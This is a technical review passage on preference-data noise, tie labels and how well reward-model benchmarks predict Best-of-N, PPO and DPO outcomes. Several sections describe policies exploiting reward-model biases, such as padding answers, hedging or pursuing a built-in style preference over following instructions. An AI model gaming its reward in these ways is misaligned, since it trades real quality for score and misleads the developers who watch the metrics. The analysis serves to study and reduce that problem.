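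The average score gap on the test pairs shrank much faster than accuracy. Wu estimates from a fitted curve that the gap halved with 16.3% of labels swapped in DeBERTa's case and 32.6% in Gemma's, and treats this as lost signal. But a model's gap should also shrink when its labels are noisier. By the noise formula, a best-fitting model's gap of 2.2 halves at about 19% swaps, and very small gaps halve at 25%. DeBERTa's figure is about what we would expect from a model with fairly large gaps. Gemma's is too high, since a best-fitting model would have lost at least half of its gap by 25%. Either Gemma stayed more confident than its labels justified, or the halfway point estimated from the curve is wrong.

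Noisier labels also strengthened the link between score and length. The Pearson correlation rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.22 with 10% of labels swapped and 0.29 with 30% swapped. If swaps had weakened every influence on the score equally, the correlation would have stayed the same. It may have risen because length is easier to learn from noisy labels than subtler signs of quality are.

The figure for 50% swaps is less clear. Wu reports in the main text that the correlation between score and length grows from 0.16 to 0.39, but 0.16 is a Pearson correlation and 0.39 is a rank correlation. The Pearson correlation at 50% is 0.15, slightly lower than with clean labels. Wu attributes this to scores shrinking toward zero, which can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying every score by the same factor leaves a correlation unchanged. Wu also describes the scores of a model trained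 on pure noise as ordered by length, but even with a rank correlation of 0.39, the longer of two random answers gets the higher score only about 63% of the time.

### Swapping the closest or the clearest pairs

Real annotators probably make more mistakes on close pairs, so Wu also swapped 30% of the labels, chosen by score gap. Swapping labels on the pairs with the lowest gaps changed 40% of DeBERTa's rankings and nearly eliminated the average gap for both models. Swapping them on the pairs with the highest gaps changed 23% of the rankings, only slightly more than random swaps did. Wu concludes that errors on ambiguous pairs are far more harmful because close pairs contribute most to learning.

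That explanation is doubtful. A correctly labelled pair changes the weights in proportion to $1-\sigma(g)$, where $g$ is the score gap. This factor is 0.5 at a gap of 0 and 0.05 at a gap of 3, so close pairs do have more influence once the model has learned the clear ones. But swapping the label on a clear pair changes its gap from 3 to −3 and raises the factor to 0.95, so by this arithmetic swapping the clear pairs should be worse.

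For the test pairs, the gap is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. Wu does not specify which model's scores ranked the training pairs, or whether the ranking used the sign of the gap or only its size. This could matter a great deal, because with signed gaps the lowest 30% would include many pairs where the model scored the rejected answer well above the chosen one, and swapping those labels might correct them.

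### Annotators who defended the answer they had rejected

The swapping experiments accompany a study of how firmly people hold their choices. Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and showed each person 20 pairs from the Anthropic test set. After four of the 20 choices, Wu showed the participant the rejected answer on the next page, under a heading that presented it as their choice, and asked them to justify it.

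Participants objected in 18 of the 200 cases. The other 91% (95% interval 86% to 94%) went unreported, and 39 of the 50 people never objected. Wu sorted the justifications by which answer they described:

| Justification | Cases |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the substitution | 18 |
| Described the answer originally chosen | 69 |
| Described the substituted answer | 42 |
| Too vague to match either answer | 71 |

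The swaps are more accurately called "unreported" than "unnoticed", because nine participants who never objected during the task described them in a questionnaire afterwards. Many people also remembered something about their original choice, since 69 justifications matched it. The clearest failures are the 42 cases in which people praised details of an answer they had just rejected.

Annotation projects record the original choice and do not switch the answers afterwards, so this result doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong. Wu's page also showed only one answer, so participants couldn't compare the two again.

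Participants agreed with the dataset's labels on only 56.1% of pairs, which is a more useful figure for estimating label noise. If they and the original annotators made independent mistakes at the same rate, about 33% of the labels on these pairs would be wrong. Wu had selected pairs with short answers, so the rate for the whole dataset may differ. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their annotators on about 63% of pairs, from which Wu infers 10% to 15% noise. The same assumption would imply about 25%. The labels were therefore probably noisier before the swaps than Wu assumes.

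Wu's evidence that weak preferences are easier to reverse comes from language models. Fifteen models picked an answer, then received a calm message that attributed the opposite choice to them. Nine models accepted the false attribution at most 1.5% of the time, and the most susceptible accepted it 33% of the time. Models accepted it more often when their preference was "weak", but Wu counted a preference as weak whenever the model had picked the answer that people rejected. This definition measures disagreement with the human label, so the result is poor evidence that human annotators are easiest to mislead on near-ties.

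### Correcting labels that reward models contradict

Other researchers have tried to find the bad labels already in Anthropic's data. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different orders and averaged the ten score gaps for each pair. The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels.

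Some of these labels look like mistakes. When a user asked how to study efficiently for a test, the annotator chose an answer that said only "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of advice. The average gap for that pair was −5.86. In a pair with a gap of 0.003, the two responses are nearly identical questions about what kind of running plan the user wants. In a pair at the high end, with a gap of 9.16, the annotator preferred a refusal to an answer that gave out a singer's home address.

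To check the ranking, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the validation pairs and divided them into groups of 500 by average gap. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the original labels in the highest group, 54.4% in the group closest to zero and 16.4% in the lowest. They then split the training data into tenths and trained a new reward model on each:

| Training pairs, by average score gap | Accuracy after training on one tenth |
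|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | Below 50% |
| Next 20% | About 50% |
| Remaining 60% | Above 50%, but not highest for the top tenth |

After their labels were flipped, the lowest 20% of pairs trained reward models about as well as ordinary data. If Wu ranked pairs by signed gap, the two experiments made similar changes to the same dataset and reached opposite conclusions. Knowing exactly how Wu ranked the pairs for swapping would help explain why.

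The below-chance result comes partly from how Wang and colleagues sorted the data. If all ten models favour long answers, for example, pairs in which people rightly preferred a short answer would fall into the lowest group. A model trained only on those pairs would learn to favour short answers and do badly on a test where people usually prefer the long answer. GPT-4's disagreement with the labels is evidence that many of them are wrong, but GPT-4 could share some of the models' biases.

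A model trained only on the ambiguous pairs does no better than chance, but adding them to clearer pairs might help, hurt or make no difference.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, an earlier report on the same experiments, finds that the training loss on the clearest tenth of pairs quickly falls to almost zero and attributes this to the model learning surface patterns. Less certain labels slowed the fall and improved accuracy. The explanation is reasonable, but the experiment did not test it by editing surface features.

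#### Softer labels

Flipping suits labels that are probably wrong. For uncertain ones, Wang and colleagues use label smoothing, which treats the label as correct with probability $1-\alpha$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(g) - \alpha\log\sigma(-g).$$

Ordinary labels push the reward gap up without limit, but smoothed labels stop pushing it up when it reaches $\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$, which is 2.9 for $\alpha = 0.05$ and 1.4 for $\alpha = 0.2$.

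Their most developed method sets the probability separately for each pair, at $\sigma(\hat\mu)$, where $\hat\mu$ is the ten models' average gap. The target for the new model's gap is then $\hat\mu$. The bad answer about studying gets a 0.3% chance of being better, which effectively flips its label. The two questions about running get 50.1%, so the method treats them as a tie.

This can remove isolated mistakes, because ten models trained on the whole dataset will tend to outvote them, but it can't remove a bias that all ten share. If they all score the longer of two equally good answers higher, the soft label trains the new model to do the same.

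Validation accuracy under ordinary training peaked after about 4,500 steps and then declined, while training with flipped or softened labels stayed stable. Ordinary training had the higher peak on the original validation labels, but not on the labels that GPT-4 had checked. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary training was fitting noise, which makes sense if the training and validation labels contain the same kinds of mistakes.

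They also used the reward models to train policies and had GPT-4-turbo compare the policies' answers on 100 harmful prompts and 100 requests for help. On the harmful prompts, the policy trained with softened labels beat ordinary RLHF 69 times and lost 7 times. On the requests for help, it won 24 times and lost 16, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Keeping only pairs with large score gaps

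A simpler remedy is to drop the close pairs. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an initial reward model on Anthropic's comparisons, ranked the pairs by how far apart it scored the two responses, and trained a new model on the top 40% to 90%.

This filter ignores the sign of the gap, so it removes different pairs from the ones Wang and colleagues distrust. It would keep the bad answer about studying, with its label unchanged, because the gap is large, and it would remove the two questions about running.

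Lin and colleagues support the filter with a calculation. Let $p$ be the chance that a random annotator would prefer the chosen answer. The ideal loss would weight the two possible labels by $p$ and $1-p$, but a dataset with one vote per pair gives all the weight to one label. The squared error in the loss for a pair is

$$(1-p)^2 g^2.$$

They conclude from this that larger gaps reduce the average error. However, they average $(1-p)^2$ and $g^2$ separately, as if the two were unrelated, even though they define $p$ as $\sigma(g)$. Without the separate averaging, the error is 0 for an exact tie, rises to 0.077 at a gap of about 1.3 and falls back to 0.020 at a gap of 3. By this measure the closest pairs cause hardly any error, so the calculation does not justify dropping them.

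The experiments are more persuasive. Lin and colleagues trained policies with the resulting reward models, and GPT-4 compared the policies' answers with the answers that people had chosen in the dataset. The table gives the policies' win rates, with the share of training pairs kept in brackets:

| Starting model | All pairs | Random subset | Pairs with the largest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B v2 | 64.8% | 61.5% (70%) | 69.9% (40%) |
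| Llama-2-7B | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
| Mistral-7B | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |

The filtered data gave the highest win rate for all three models, but these are the best results from several subset sizes, which exaggerates the benefit somewhat. For Mistral-7B, the best random subset also beat the full dataset by 4.5 points, so part of the improvement from filtering may be luck or selection. Performance generally worsened when the filter kept less than half of the data. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the remaining preferences being too simple.

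Pairwise accuracy hardly changed. The filtered reward models did better on what Lin and colleagues call calibrated accuracy, the average probability that the scores imply for the chosen answer. But calibrated accuracy can rise just because the gaps between scores grow. A model that is right on 70% of pairs has a calibrated accuracy of 55% if every gap is 0.5 and 65% if every gap is 2. Training on large-gap pairs should widen the gaps, so the higher calibrated accuracy is not good evidence that the filtered models are better at identifying the preferred answer.

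### Margins and graded labels

Developers who collect strength ratings can use them instead of estimating strength with another model. For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues required a larger score gap, or margin, for pairs with stronger ratings. Their appendix reports that the margin raised the helpfulness model's accuracy by one to two points on "significantly better" pairs and by less than a point on other pairs. The larger of the two margin settings did slightly worse than the smaller on the closest pairs. This is what we would expect from a loss that emphasizes the clear pairs.

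*ResponseRank*, which Kaufmann and colleagues tested on MultiPref, uses preference strength more cautiously, only to determine which pairs should have larger gaps than others.

Graded labels give each pair a target reward gap instead of a minimum one. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) convert each verdict to a number $z$ between 0 and 1 and use the label-smoothing loss with $z$ in place of $1-\alpha$. A clear win has $z = 1$, "slightly better" might have $z = 0.75$, and a tie has $z = 0.5$. With these values, training pushes the gap toward 1.1 for "slightly better" and 0 for a tie. Developers often discard this information. According to Liu and colleagues, Meta treated the top two of four ratings as equivalent when training Llama 3 and dropped the pairs with weaker ratings.

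Liu and colleagues base their theory on one assumption, that the average label for a pair equals the share of the population that prefers the first answer. Suppose that share is 80%. With only two options, 80% of labels are 1 and the rest are 0, so the variance is 0.16. With a tie option, 60% of labels could be 1 and 40% could be 0.5. The average is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06. They prove that finer scales of this kind tighten a standard bound on the error of a model trained on limited data.

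Giving "slightly better" a value of 0.75 relies on the strong assumption that 75% of people would prefer that answer. If everyone would notice a slight difference, the right value is close to 1. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer. That would make the numbers consistent with the theory, but people may not be good at estimating such percentages.

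An experiment compared reward models trained with a binary scale, a three-level scale, a five-level scale and exact probabilities. Finer labels led to more accurate models on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Another experiment kept the number of training pairs constant and replaced some of the pairs that had winners with ties. This also improved learning, but only up to a certain proportion of ties.

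### How a surface feature gains weight

One reason to keep ties is to reduce noise. Another is that ties can weaken a model's reliance on surface features. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) develop this second idea mathematically in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. They study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry loss, with a score based on how much more likely the model has become to write an answer since training began.

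Their theory assumes that the score is a weighted sum of features, some core and some spurious. Take one feature of each kind, substance and length. For each pair, let $\Delta_c$ be the winner's substance minus the loser's and $\Delta_s$ the same difference in length. When score gaps are small, training on unlimited data settles at the weights $w_c$ and $w_s$ that solve

$$E[\Delta_c^2]\,w_c + E[\Delta_c\Delta_s]\,w_s = 2E[\Delta_c],$$
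$$E[\Delta_c\Delta_s]\,w_c + E[\Delta_s^2]\,w_s = 2E[\Delta_s].$$

In the equations, length can gain weight in two ways. Winners may be longer on average, which makes $E[\Delta_s]$ nonzero. Length may also go together with substance, which makes $E[\Delta_c\Delta_s]$ nonzero and shifts some of the weight meant for substance onto length.

A small example shows how the routes interact. Suppose that one answer in each pair has one unit more substance and one answer is one unit longer, and that the winner has more substance in 60% of pairs:

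| Winner is longer | Longer answer has more substance | Weight on substance | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% of pairs | 50% of pairs | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% of pairs | 75% of pairs | 0.53 | −0.27 |
| 55% of pairs | 75% of pairs | 0.40 | 0 |

In the first row, length predicts the winner by itself and gets a positive weight. In the second, longer answers usually have more substance but win only half the time, so the model learns to penalise length. In the third, both effects occur and cancel exactly.

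Moya and colleagues prove that the weight on the spurious feature is "generically" not zero, meaning that it can be zero only in special cases. The third row shows an important special case, in which annotators judge substance alone and length is only correlated with it. The post *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, which presents the paper's results to a wider audience, argues that the problem arises even if the labels perfectly match true quality. That holds only if length still helps predict the winner after the model has used everything it can represent about quality. The theorem therefore does not show that reliance on length is inevitable, though it is plausible in practice because real models represent quality imperfectly.

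Once a training distribution produces such a weight, more data of the same kind won't remove it. The equations contain only averages, which a larger sample estimates more precisely, so the model converges more tightly on the same weight.

Moya and colleagues tested this with a small neural network and artificial data. When they reversed the spurious correlation in the test, accuracy was about 25%, and it stayed there as they increased the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the training data, accuracy reached about 70% with 32,000 pairs.

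### How a tie removes weight

For tie training, Moya and colleagues pair equally good answers that differ in surface features and label one of them the winner at random. This needs no change to the loss, and on average it is the same as giving the pair Liu and colleagues' tie label of 0.5.

Suppose the model has a weight of 1.5 on substance and 0.6 on each extra hundred words. It compares two versions of a pancake recipe with identical instructions, one padded with 200 extra words. Because the substance is the same, the score gap comes entirely from length and is $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$. The model therefore gives the padded version a 77% chance of being better.

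If the label names the padded version, the model is only slightly surprised. The push on the length weight is the remaining 23% times the length difference, or $+0.46$. If the label names the short version, the push is 77% times the length difference, or $-1.54$. With random labels the average is

$$\frac{0.46 - 1.54}{2} = -0.54.$$

A training step of size 0.1 would lower the length weight from 0.60 to about 0.55. The substance weight would not change, because its push is multiplied by the difference in substance, which is zero. As the length weight approaches zero, the two pushes become equal and opposite, so the tie has no further effect.

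Moya and colleagues give the general formula in their follow-up paper, *Selective Tie Learning*. For a tie with score gap $m$ and surface difference $d$, the average gradient is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)d,$$

where $\beta$ is a scaling constant in DPO, equal to 1 in the recipe example. Training moves the spurious weights in the opposite direction. The formula shows that ties are not equally useful. If the model already scores the two answers equally, training on the tie changes nothing.

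Other training pairs still reward length, which works against the change. Features can also interact, so a tie that reduces reliance on one feature may increase it on another. The follow-up paper derives an estimate of each tie's total effect. It also derives a substitute that takes much less computation, which is to pick the ties with the largest score gaps.

### Results with language models

Both papers test tie training on an artificial hotel task with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model. The model reads two hotel profiles and recommends one. In the first paper's version, price, distance, rating and amenities determine which hotel is better. Details such as lobby size and the age of the building do not, but they correlate almost perfectly with quality in the training data. The tests keep that correlation, remove it or reverse it:

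| Training data | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with winners only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in surface details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ greatly in surface details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The ties raised accuracy by 23 points when the correlation was reversed and did not lower it when the correlation stayed the same. The models with ties also trained on more data, but that can't explain the 10-point difference between the two kinds of tie. A model that ignored the surface details completely should do about equally well on all three tests, so the ties did not remove every effect of those details.

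The share of ties in the training data is unclear. Moya and colleagues define $\alpha$ as the share of training pairs with winners and set it to 0.3, which would make 70% of the data ties. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* describes the same experiment as using 30% ties. Estimating the method's cost would require knowing which figure is right.

Choosing ties carefully can reduce the number of ties needed. In *Selective Tie Learning*, 500 ties picked at random gave 74.6% accuracy on a similar hotel task with the correlation reversed, while the 500 ties with the largest score gaps gave 92.1%. In another task, the preferred answer was always the safe one, and it usually contained more emojis in training but fewer in the test. Accuracy on that task was 59.3% with random ties and 68.4% with selected ties.

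Filters for ordinary labels treat a large score gap in the label's direction as a reason to trust the label, whereas in this method a large gap on a tied pair shows that the model is reacting to something that should not matter. The method works in the hotel and emoji tasks because the researchers built the ties themselves. If annotators supplied the ties, the pairs with the largest gaps might include some where the annotator missed a factual error that the model's scores reflected. Selecting those pairs would teach the model to ignore the error.

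### The same pair with a winner, a tie or no label

The case for dropping weak labels and the case for keeping ties sound incompatible, but they concern different labels for similar pairs. The two pancake recipes show the difference. The table gives the average push on the length weight of 0.6, and the weight at which training on many such pairs would stop if no other data interfered:

| Treatment of the pair | Average push | Final length weight |
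|---|---|---|
| Annotators always pick the padded version | +0.46 | Keeps rising |
| Annotators pick the padded version 60% of the time | −0.34 | 0.20 |
| Soft label from models that share the gap of 1.2 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Pair dropped | 0 | 0.60 |
| Pair labelled as a tie | −0.54 | 0 |

When annotators must pick a winner in a near-tie, the model learns whatever habit they use to choose. If that habit is strong, dropping the pair is better than keeping the label. If it is weak, training on the forced choices can still reduce an excessive preference for length, though not to zero. Dropping the pair keeps the model from learning the habit but doesn't reduce its existing reliance on length. Only labeling the pair a tie pushes that reliance all the way toward zero.

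*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* similarly argues against asking annotators to pick the slightly better of two nearly equal answers. Surface features are especially likely to sway that choice, so the winning answers would tend to have more of them, and training could make the model rely on them more. The post also notes that some companies seem to collect tie votes already but leave them out of training.

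Tie labels can carry the same bias. Suppose annotators like long answers and call two answers equal when the longer one is slightly worse. Training on that tie teaches the model that extra length makes up for lower quality. More careful judges would help, but the model would still learn any bias that remained in their ties. Ties made by rewriting an answer avoid this problem, as long as the rewriting leaves quality unchanged.

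So far, the evidence for this reconciliation comes from separate studies that each cover part of it. Wang and colleagues and Lin and colleagues used real human labels, but they identified weak pairs by reward-model scores and did not measure whether their methods changed reliance on length. Moya and colleagues measured reliance on surface features directly, but in tasks where they controlled those features and with a language model of only 1 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues compared binary labels with labels that allow ties, but they assumed that forced choices are unbiased, which excludes the bias that makes such choices harmful.

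To test this directly, researchers could take real pairs that a careful panel judges equal and ask ordinary annotators to pick a winner for each. They could then train three reward models on otherwise identical data, where one sees these pairs with the forced winners, one sees them labeled as ties, and one doesn't see them. Padding a fixed set of correct answers, as in *One Bias After Another*, would show how much each treatment changed the models' response to length.

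## Whether the divided scores predict how a trained model behaves

Developers test reward models to get better policies, but they disagree about which comparisons matter most for that. Touvron and colleagues, who built Llama 2, held that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for improving the chat model. The opposing view is that accuracy on similar answers matters more, because a reward model in use mostly compares answers from one policy, which are often close in quality.

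The best argument for clear pairs is that mistakes on them do more harm. Sending an insulting thank-you note is much worse than sending the slightly less graceful of two good ones. Labels on clear pairs are also more reliable, so a low score on them is more likely to be due to errors by the model.

The best argument for testing reward models on near-ties is that good policies rarely write anything as bad as an insulting note, so a reward model that can only reject such responses soon becomes of little use. Malik and colleagues met this problem when choosing a policy for their Best-of-N tests. Several strong chat models got so many of their 16 answers right that the researchers could learn little about the reward models from the results, so they used a weaker policy.

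### Which pairs decide a Best-of-N choice

Suppose an early policy writes four answers with true qualities of 8.0, 7.8, 7.5 and 2.0, and a later policy writes four with qualities of 8.0, 7.8, 7.7 and 7.5. Model F always rejects the bad answer but picks at random among the good ones. Model G ranks the good answers perfectly but puts the bad one first on one prompt in ten. The average quality of the chosen answer is:

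| How the answer is chosen | Early policy | Later policy |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.33 | 7.75 |
| Model F, reliable on clear pairs | 7.77 | 7.75 |
| Model G, reliable on near-ties | 7.40 | 8.00 |

With the early policy, half of the six possible pairs are near-ties. Model F can't rank the responses in any of those pairs, yet it still gets 86% of the available improvement. With the later policy, Model F does no better than chance because the result depends entirely on near-ties, but the available improvement is only a quarter of a point.

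As more answers are drawn per prompt, the best two get closer in quality. If quality is normally distributed, they differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average when N, the number of answers, is 2, and by 0.48 when N is 16. Drawing more answers also makes it more likely that a rare, serious scoring error decides which one is chosen. Suppose one answer in 50 is bad but scores higher than every good answer. Such answers would lower accuracy on a pairwise test by only about 4 points, but one of them would be chosen on 28% of prompts at N = 16 and 73% at N = 64.

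So Touvron and colleagues are probably right about early training and rare failures, and near-ties matter more as the policy improves. A direct test would measure accuracy at each strength of preference and compare it with how the resulting policies behave. The three main studies linking benchmark scores to policies divided their tests in other ways.

### Correlations with Best-of-N results

The largest comparison is for RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues had the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT write 16 answers to each prompt from seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. Each of 113 reward models then picked the answers it scored highest. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked. If the models were independent, the 95% interval would be about 0.82 to 0.91, but many share training data and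 a base model, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The correlation also depends on how much the answers vary in quality. The researchers deliberately chose a policy whose answers differed in quality, which is when telling clearly good answers from clearly bad ones helps most. The benchmark might be less predictive for a strong policy whose answers are nearly all correct.

Among the benchmark's six subsets, Factuality had the highest correlation with the Best-of-N results, while Ties and Focus had lower ones. Malik and colleagues suggest that this is because none of the seven sets of tasks directly uses the skills that Ties and Focus test. The correlation for Ties is also lower because an arbitrary preference between two correct answers to a mathematics problem doesn't change the result, so Best-of-N on such tasks can't penalise low specificity.

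Liu and colleagues also found that reward models with higher scores on RM-Bench gave larger Best-of-N improvements in coding and mathematics.

### Reinforcement learning and the reward model's lineage

The results were much less clear for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 of their reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Before this training, Tulu 3 8B SFT averaged 54.1 on their nine test tasks.

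| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu-based, deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu-based, different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

"Matching prompts" means the reward model's training data included the collection of prompts used for PPO. The three Llama-based models had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among 16 answers. Yet they improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, while the nine Tulu-based models in the first row improved it by 5.4 to 6.6.

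Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for reinforcement learning should come from the same lineage as the policy. They use "lineage" narrowly, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct count as separate lineages even though they share a base model and differ only in later training. The gap between lineages remained when the researchers loosened the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. However, the evidence comes from three reward models from one other lineage.

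The cause is unclear. The Llama-based models were the best at choosing among Tulu's answers in the Best-of-N test, so unfamiliarity with Tulu's writing can't be the whole explanation. The problem may begin when training moves the policy toward answers it rarely wrote before. The size of the score gaps could also be a cause, since it affects reinforcement learning but not Best-of-N.

RewardBench 2 scores hardly predicted the PPO results among the nine models in the first row either, with a correlation of −0.26. Adding the three deliberately poor models raises the correlation to 0.88. The benchmark can therefore identify a very bad reward model, but it didn't help to choose among reasonable ones. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each PPO run, which probably makes the reward models look more alike because it hides any damage from training for too long.

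The original RewardBench, RM-Bench and Frick and colleagues' tests had the same blind spot. All of them gave the Llama-based models high scores.

### RM-Bench and policies with less style bias

Liu and colleagues used slices of RM-Bench to predict PPO results. They studied four reward models, trained on different preference datasets of 60,000 examples each, and the four policies trained with those models. For mathematics and safety, they compared the policies' results with hard accuracy, which covers pairs where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. For code, they used normal accuracy, which covers pairs where the styles match, because code answers tend to be formatted alike.

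The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07) for RM-Bench and 0.21 (p = 0.51) for the original RewardBench. Both p-values are consistent with 12 data points, one for each of four reward models in each of three subjects. Assuming 12 independent points, the 95% intervals are roughly −0.03 to 0.85 and −0.41 to 0.70, so the data don't establish that RM-Bench is the better predictor. These intervals are too narrow, because points from the same reward model aren't independent. Since Liu and colleagues used one slice per subject, the result doesn't show whether hard accuracy predicts better than normal or easy accuracy.

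A separate comparison used hard accuracy on chat prompts alone. Arena-Hard-Auto, an automatic test of chat models, gives scores with and without an adjustment for length and Markdown. Policies trained with reward models that had higher hard accuracy relied less on style for their scores. A similar comparison on AlpacaEval, another chat test, used only pairs with a concise right answer and a longer wrong one, and showed the same pattern for length.

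This is the most direct evidence that a style-controlled slice predicts the corresponding behaviour in a policy. The link is also plausible, since training is less likely to make a policy pad its answers if padding doesn't increase the reward. But with only four reward models, even a perfect match between the two rankings would occur by chance one time in 24.

### Human votes on trained policies

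Frick and colleagues tested whether reward-model accuracy predicts what people think of the resulting policy. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine reward models scored the answers, and the researchers built a preference dataset from each model's scores. The chosen answer had the highest score, and the rejected answer came from a random position in the ranking. They then trained nine copies of the policy with DPO and collected 12,190 votes in Chatbot Arena on the trained copies and three unmodified models.

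Frick and colleagues' main result is a correlation of 0.77 between benchmark scores and the policies' Arena scores. With nine reward models, the 95% interval is about 0.22 to 0.95. Scoring each reward model by the lower end of its accuracies across categories, such as coding, mathematics and easy prompts, raised the correlation to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a reward model's weakest area, which makes sense, but nine models are too few to distinguish 0.80 from 0.77.

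The published scores also allow a comparison of slices. These correlations use each reward model's accuracy and its policy's Arena score:

| Accuracy measured on | Correlation with Arena score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs with a winner | 0.71 | 0.08 to 0.93 |
| Pairs with similar answers | 0.70 | 0.08 to 0.93 |
| Pairs won by the shorter answer | −0.36 | −0.82 to 0.40 |

Accuracy on the similar pairs predicts how a trained model behaves no better than accuracy on the full set. This is weak evidence against the idea that near-ties matter, because the "similar" pairs may not be near-ties.

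The negative correlation for pairs where the preferred answer was shorter comes mainly from two reward models. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward was the most accurate of the nine on these pairs, at 62.7%, but its policy had the lowest Arena score. InternLM2-7B-Reward was the least accurate, at 45.8%, and its policy came third. Arena scores adjusted for style give almost the same correlation, −0.37, so a preference for long answers among voters does not seem to explain the result. With so few models, the true relationship could be positive or negative.

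These figures are consistent with the RM-Bench result, because a reward model that isn't swayed by length could produce a policy that has less style bias but that people don't prefer overall. The subset of comparisons in which the shorter response won also overrepresents votes against the majority, as Arena-StyleConflict does, so high accuracy on it isn't always desirable.

DPO may also favour clear pairs, because the chosen answer is always the one the reward model scores highest out of 16, and the rejected one usually ranks well below it. Mistakes about the order of two middling answers therefore rarely affect the training data. Reinforcement learning that uses every answer's score could give a different result.

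### Selection with a corrupted reward model

Wu ran a controlled experiment on how a reward model's accuracy affects the answers it selects, using the reward models trained on swapped labels. Gemma-3n-E4B, a small Google model, wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each corrupted reward model selected the answer it scored highest, starting with the first answer alone, then choosing from 2, 4 and so on up to 64. The reward model trained on the original labels judged the selected answers.

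The measured improvement shrank as the share of swapped labels rose. At 50%, choosing the best of 64 answers was no better than taking one at random, yet the corrupted reward model's score for its choice kept rising with the number of answers to choose from.

That rise would occur even if the scores were random, because the highest of 64 numbers is on average higher than the highest of two. A developer who watches only the reward model's scores will therefore see apparent progress whether or not the answers improve.

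Wu describes this as a failure at levels of corruption that standard accuracy can't detect. That description fits the 10% condition, where accuracy barely fell, but not the 50% condition, where it fell to chance.

The judge is also a learned model, trained on the same noisy human labels. If the judge and a corrupted model both favour long answers, the judge will count the selection of a longer answer as an improvement. The models with 10% or 20% of labels swapped share most of their training labels with the judge, so their measured improvements may be too large. People could compare a few hundred of the selected answers with random ones to check how much of the improvement is real.

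### How small score gaps become a training signal

Best-of-N makes an arbitrary choice between equal answers and then stops. Reinforcement learning can turn the same arbitrary preference into a habit. Many algorithms reward an answer for scoring above the average of a batch of answers to the same prompt. One common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, also divides the difference by the batch's standard deviation:

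$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\operatorname{sd}(r)}.$$

A positive $A_i$ makes answer $i$ more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Here are three batches of four answers:

| Batch | Raw scores | Normalised scores |
|---|---|---|
| All equally good | 2.00, 2.02, 2.04, 2.06 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Very different in quality | 0, 2, 4, 6 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Three good, one bad | 2.00, 2.02, 2.06, −4.00 | 0.57, 0.57, 0.59, −1.73 |

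The gaps in the first batch are a hundredth the size of those in the second, but after normalisation the two are identical. In the third batch, the bad answer accounts for nearly all the variation, so the small gaps between good answers barely matter. As a policy improves and bad answers become rarer, more batches will look like the first one, and the reward model's arbitrary preferences will have more influence.

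If those preferences were random, the updates would mostly cancel out, but they accumulate when the scores follow a feature that the policy can learn. For example, if the reward model adds 0.02 for each hedging phrase, the answer with the most hedging receives the most reinforcement in every batch of equally good answers, and the policy learns to hedge. Viswanathan and colleagues make this argument more generally, treating a reward model's bias as a learnable function of the answer that is often easier to learn than quality.

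Viswanathan and colleagues argue that variation in a reward model's scores helps training when it is between good and bad answers, but harms it when it is among equally good ones. This qualifies earlier work, which suggested that a reward model needs widely spread scores to give a policy enough to learn from.

Grouping close scores, as on the Ties subset, can remove the harmful variation. If all four answers in the first batch fall into one group, every difference from the average is zero and the batch provides no training signal for the policy.

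They tested this with a reward that combined instruction following with an irrelevant preference about style. Policies trained on the raw reward pursued the style at the expense of following instructions, while those trained on grouped scores kept their ability to follow instructions. The experiment shows that the mechanism can do damage, but not how often it does so with ordinary reward models, because the researchers added the style preference themselves.

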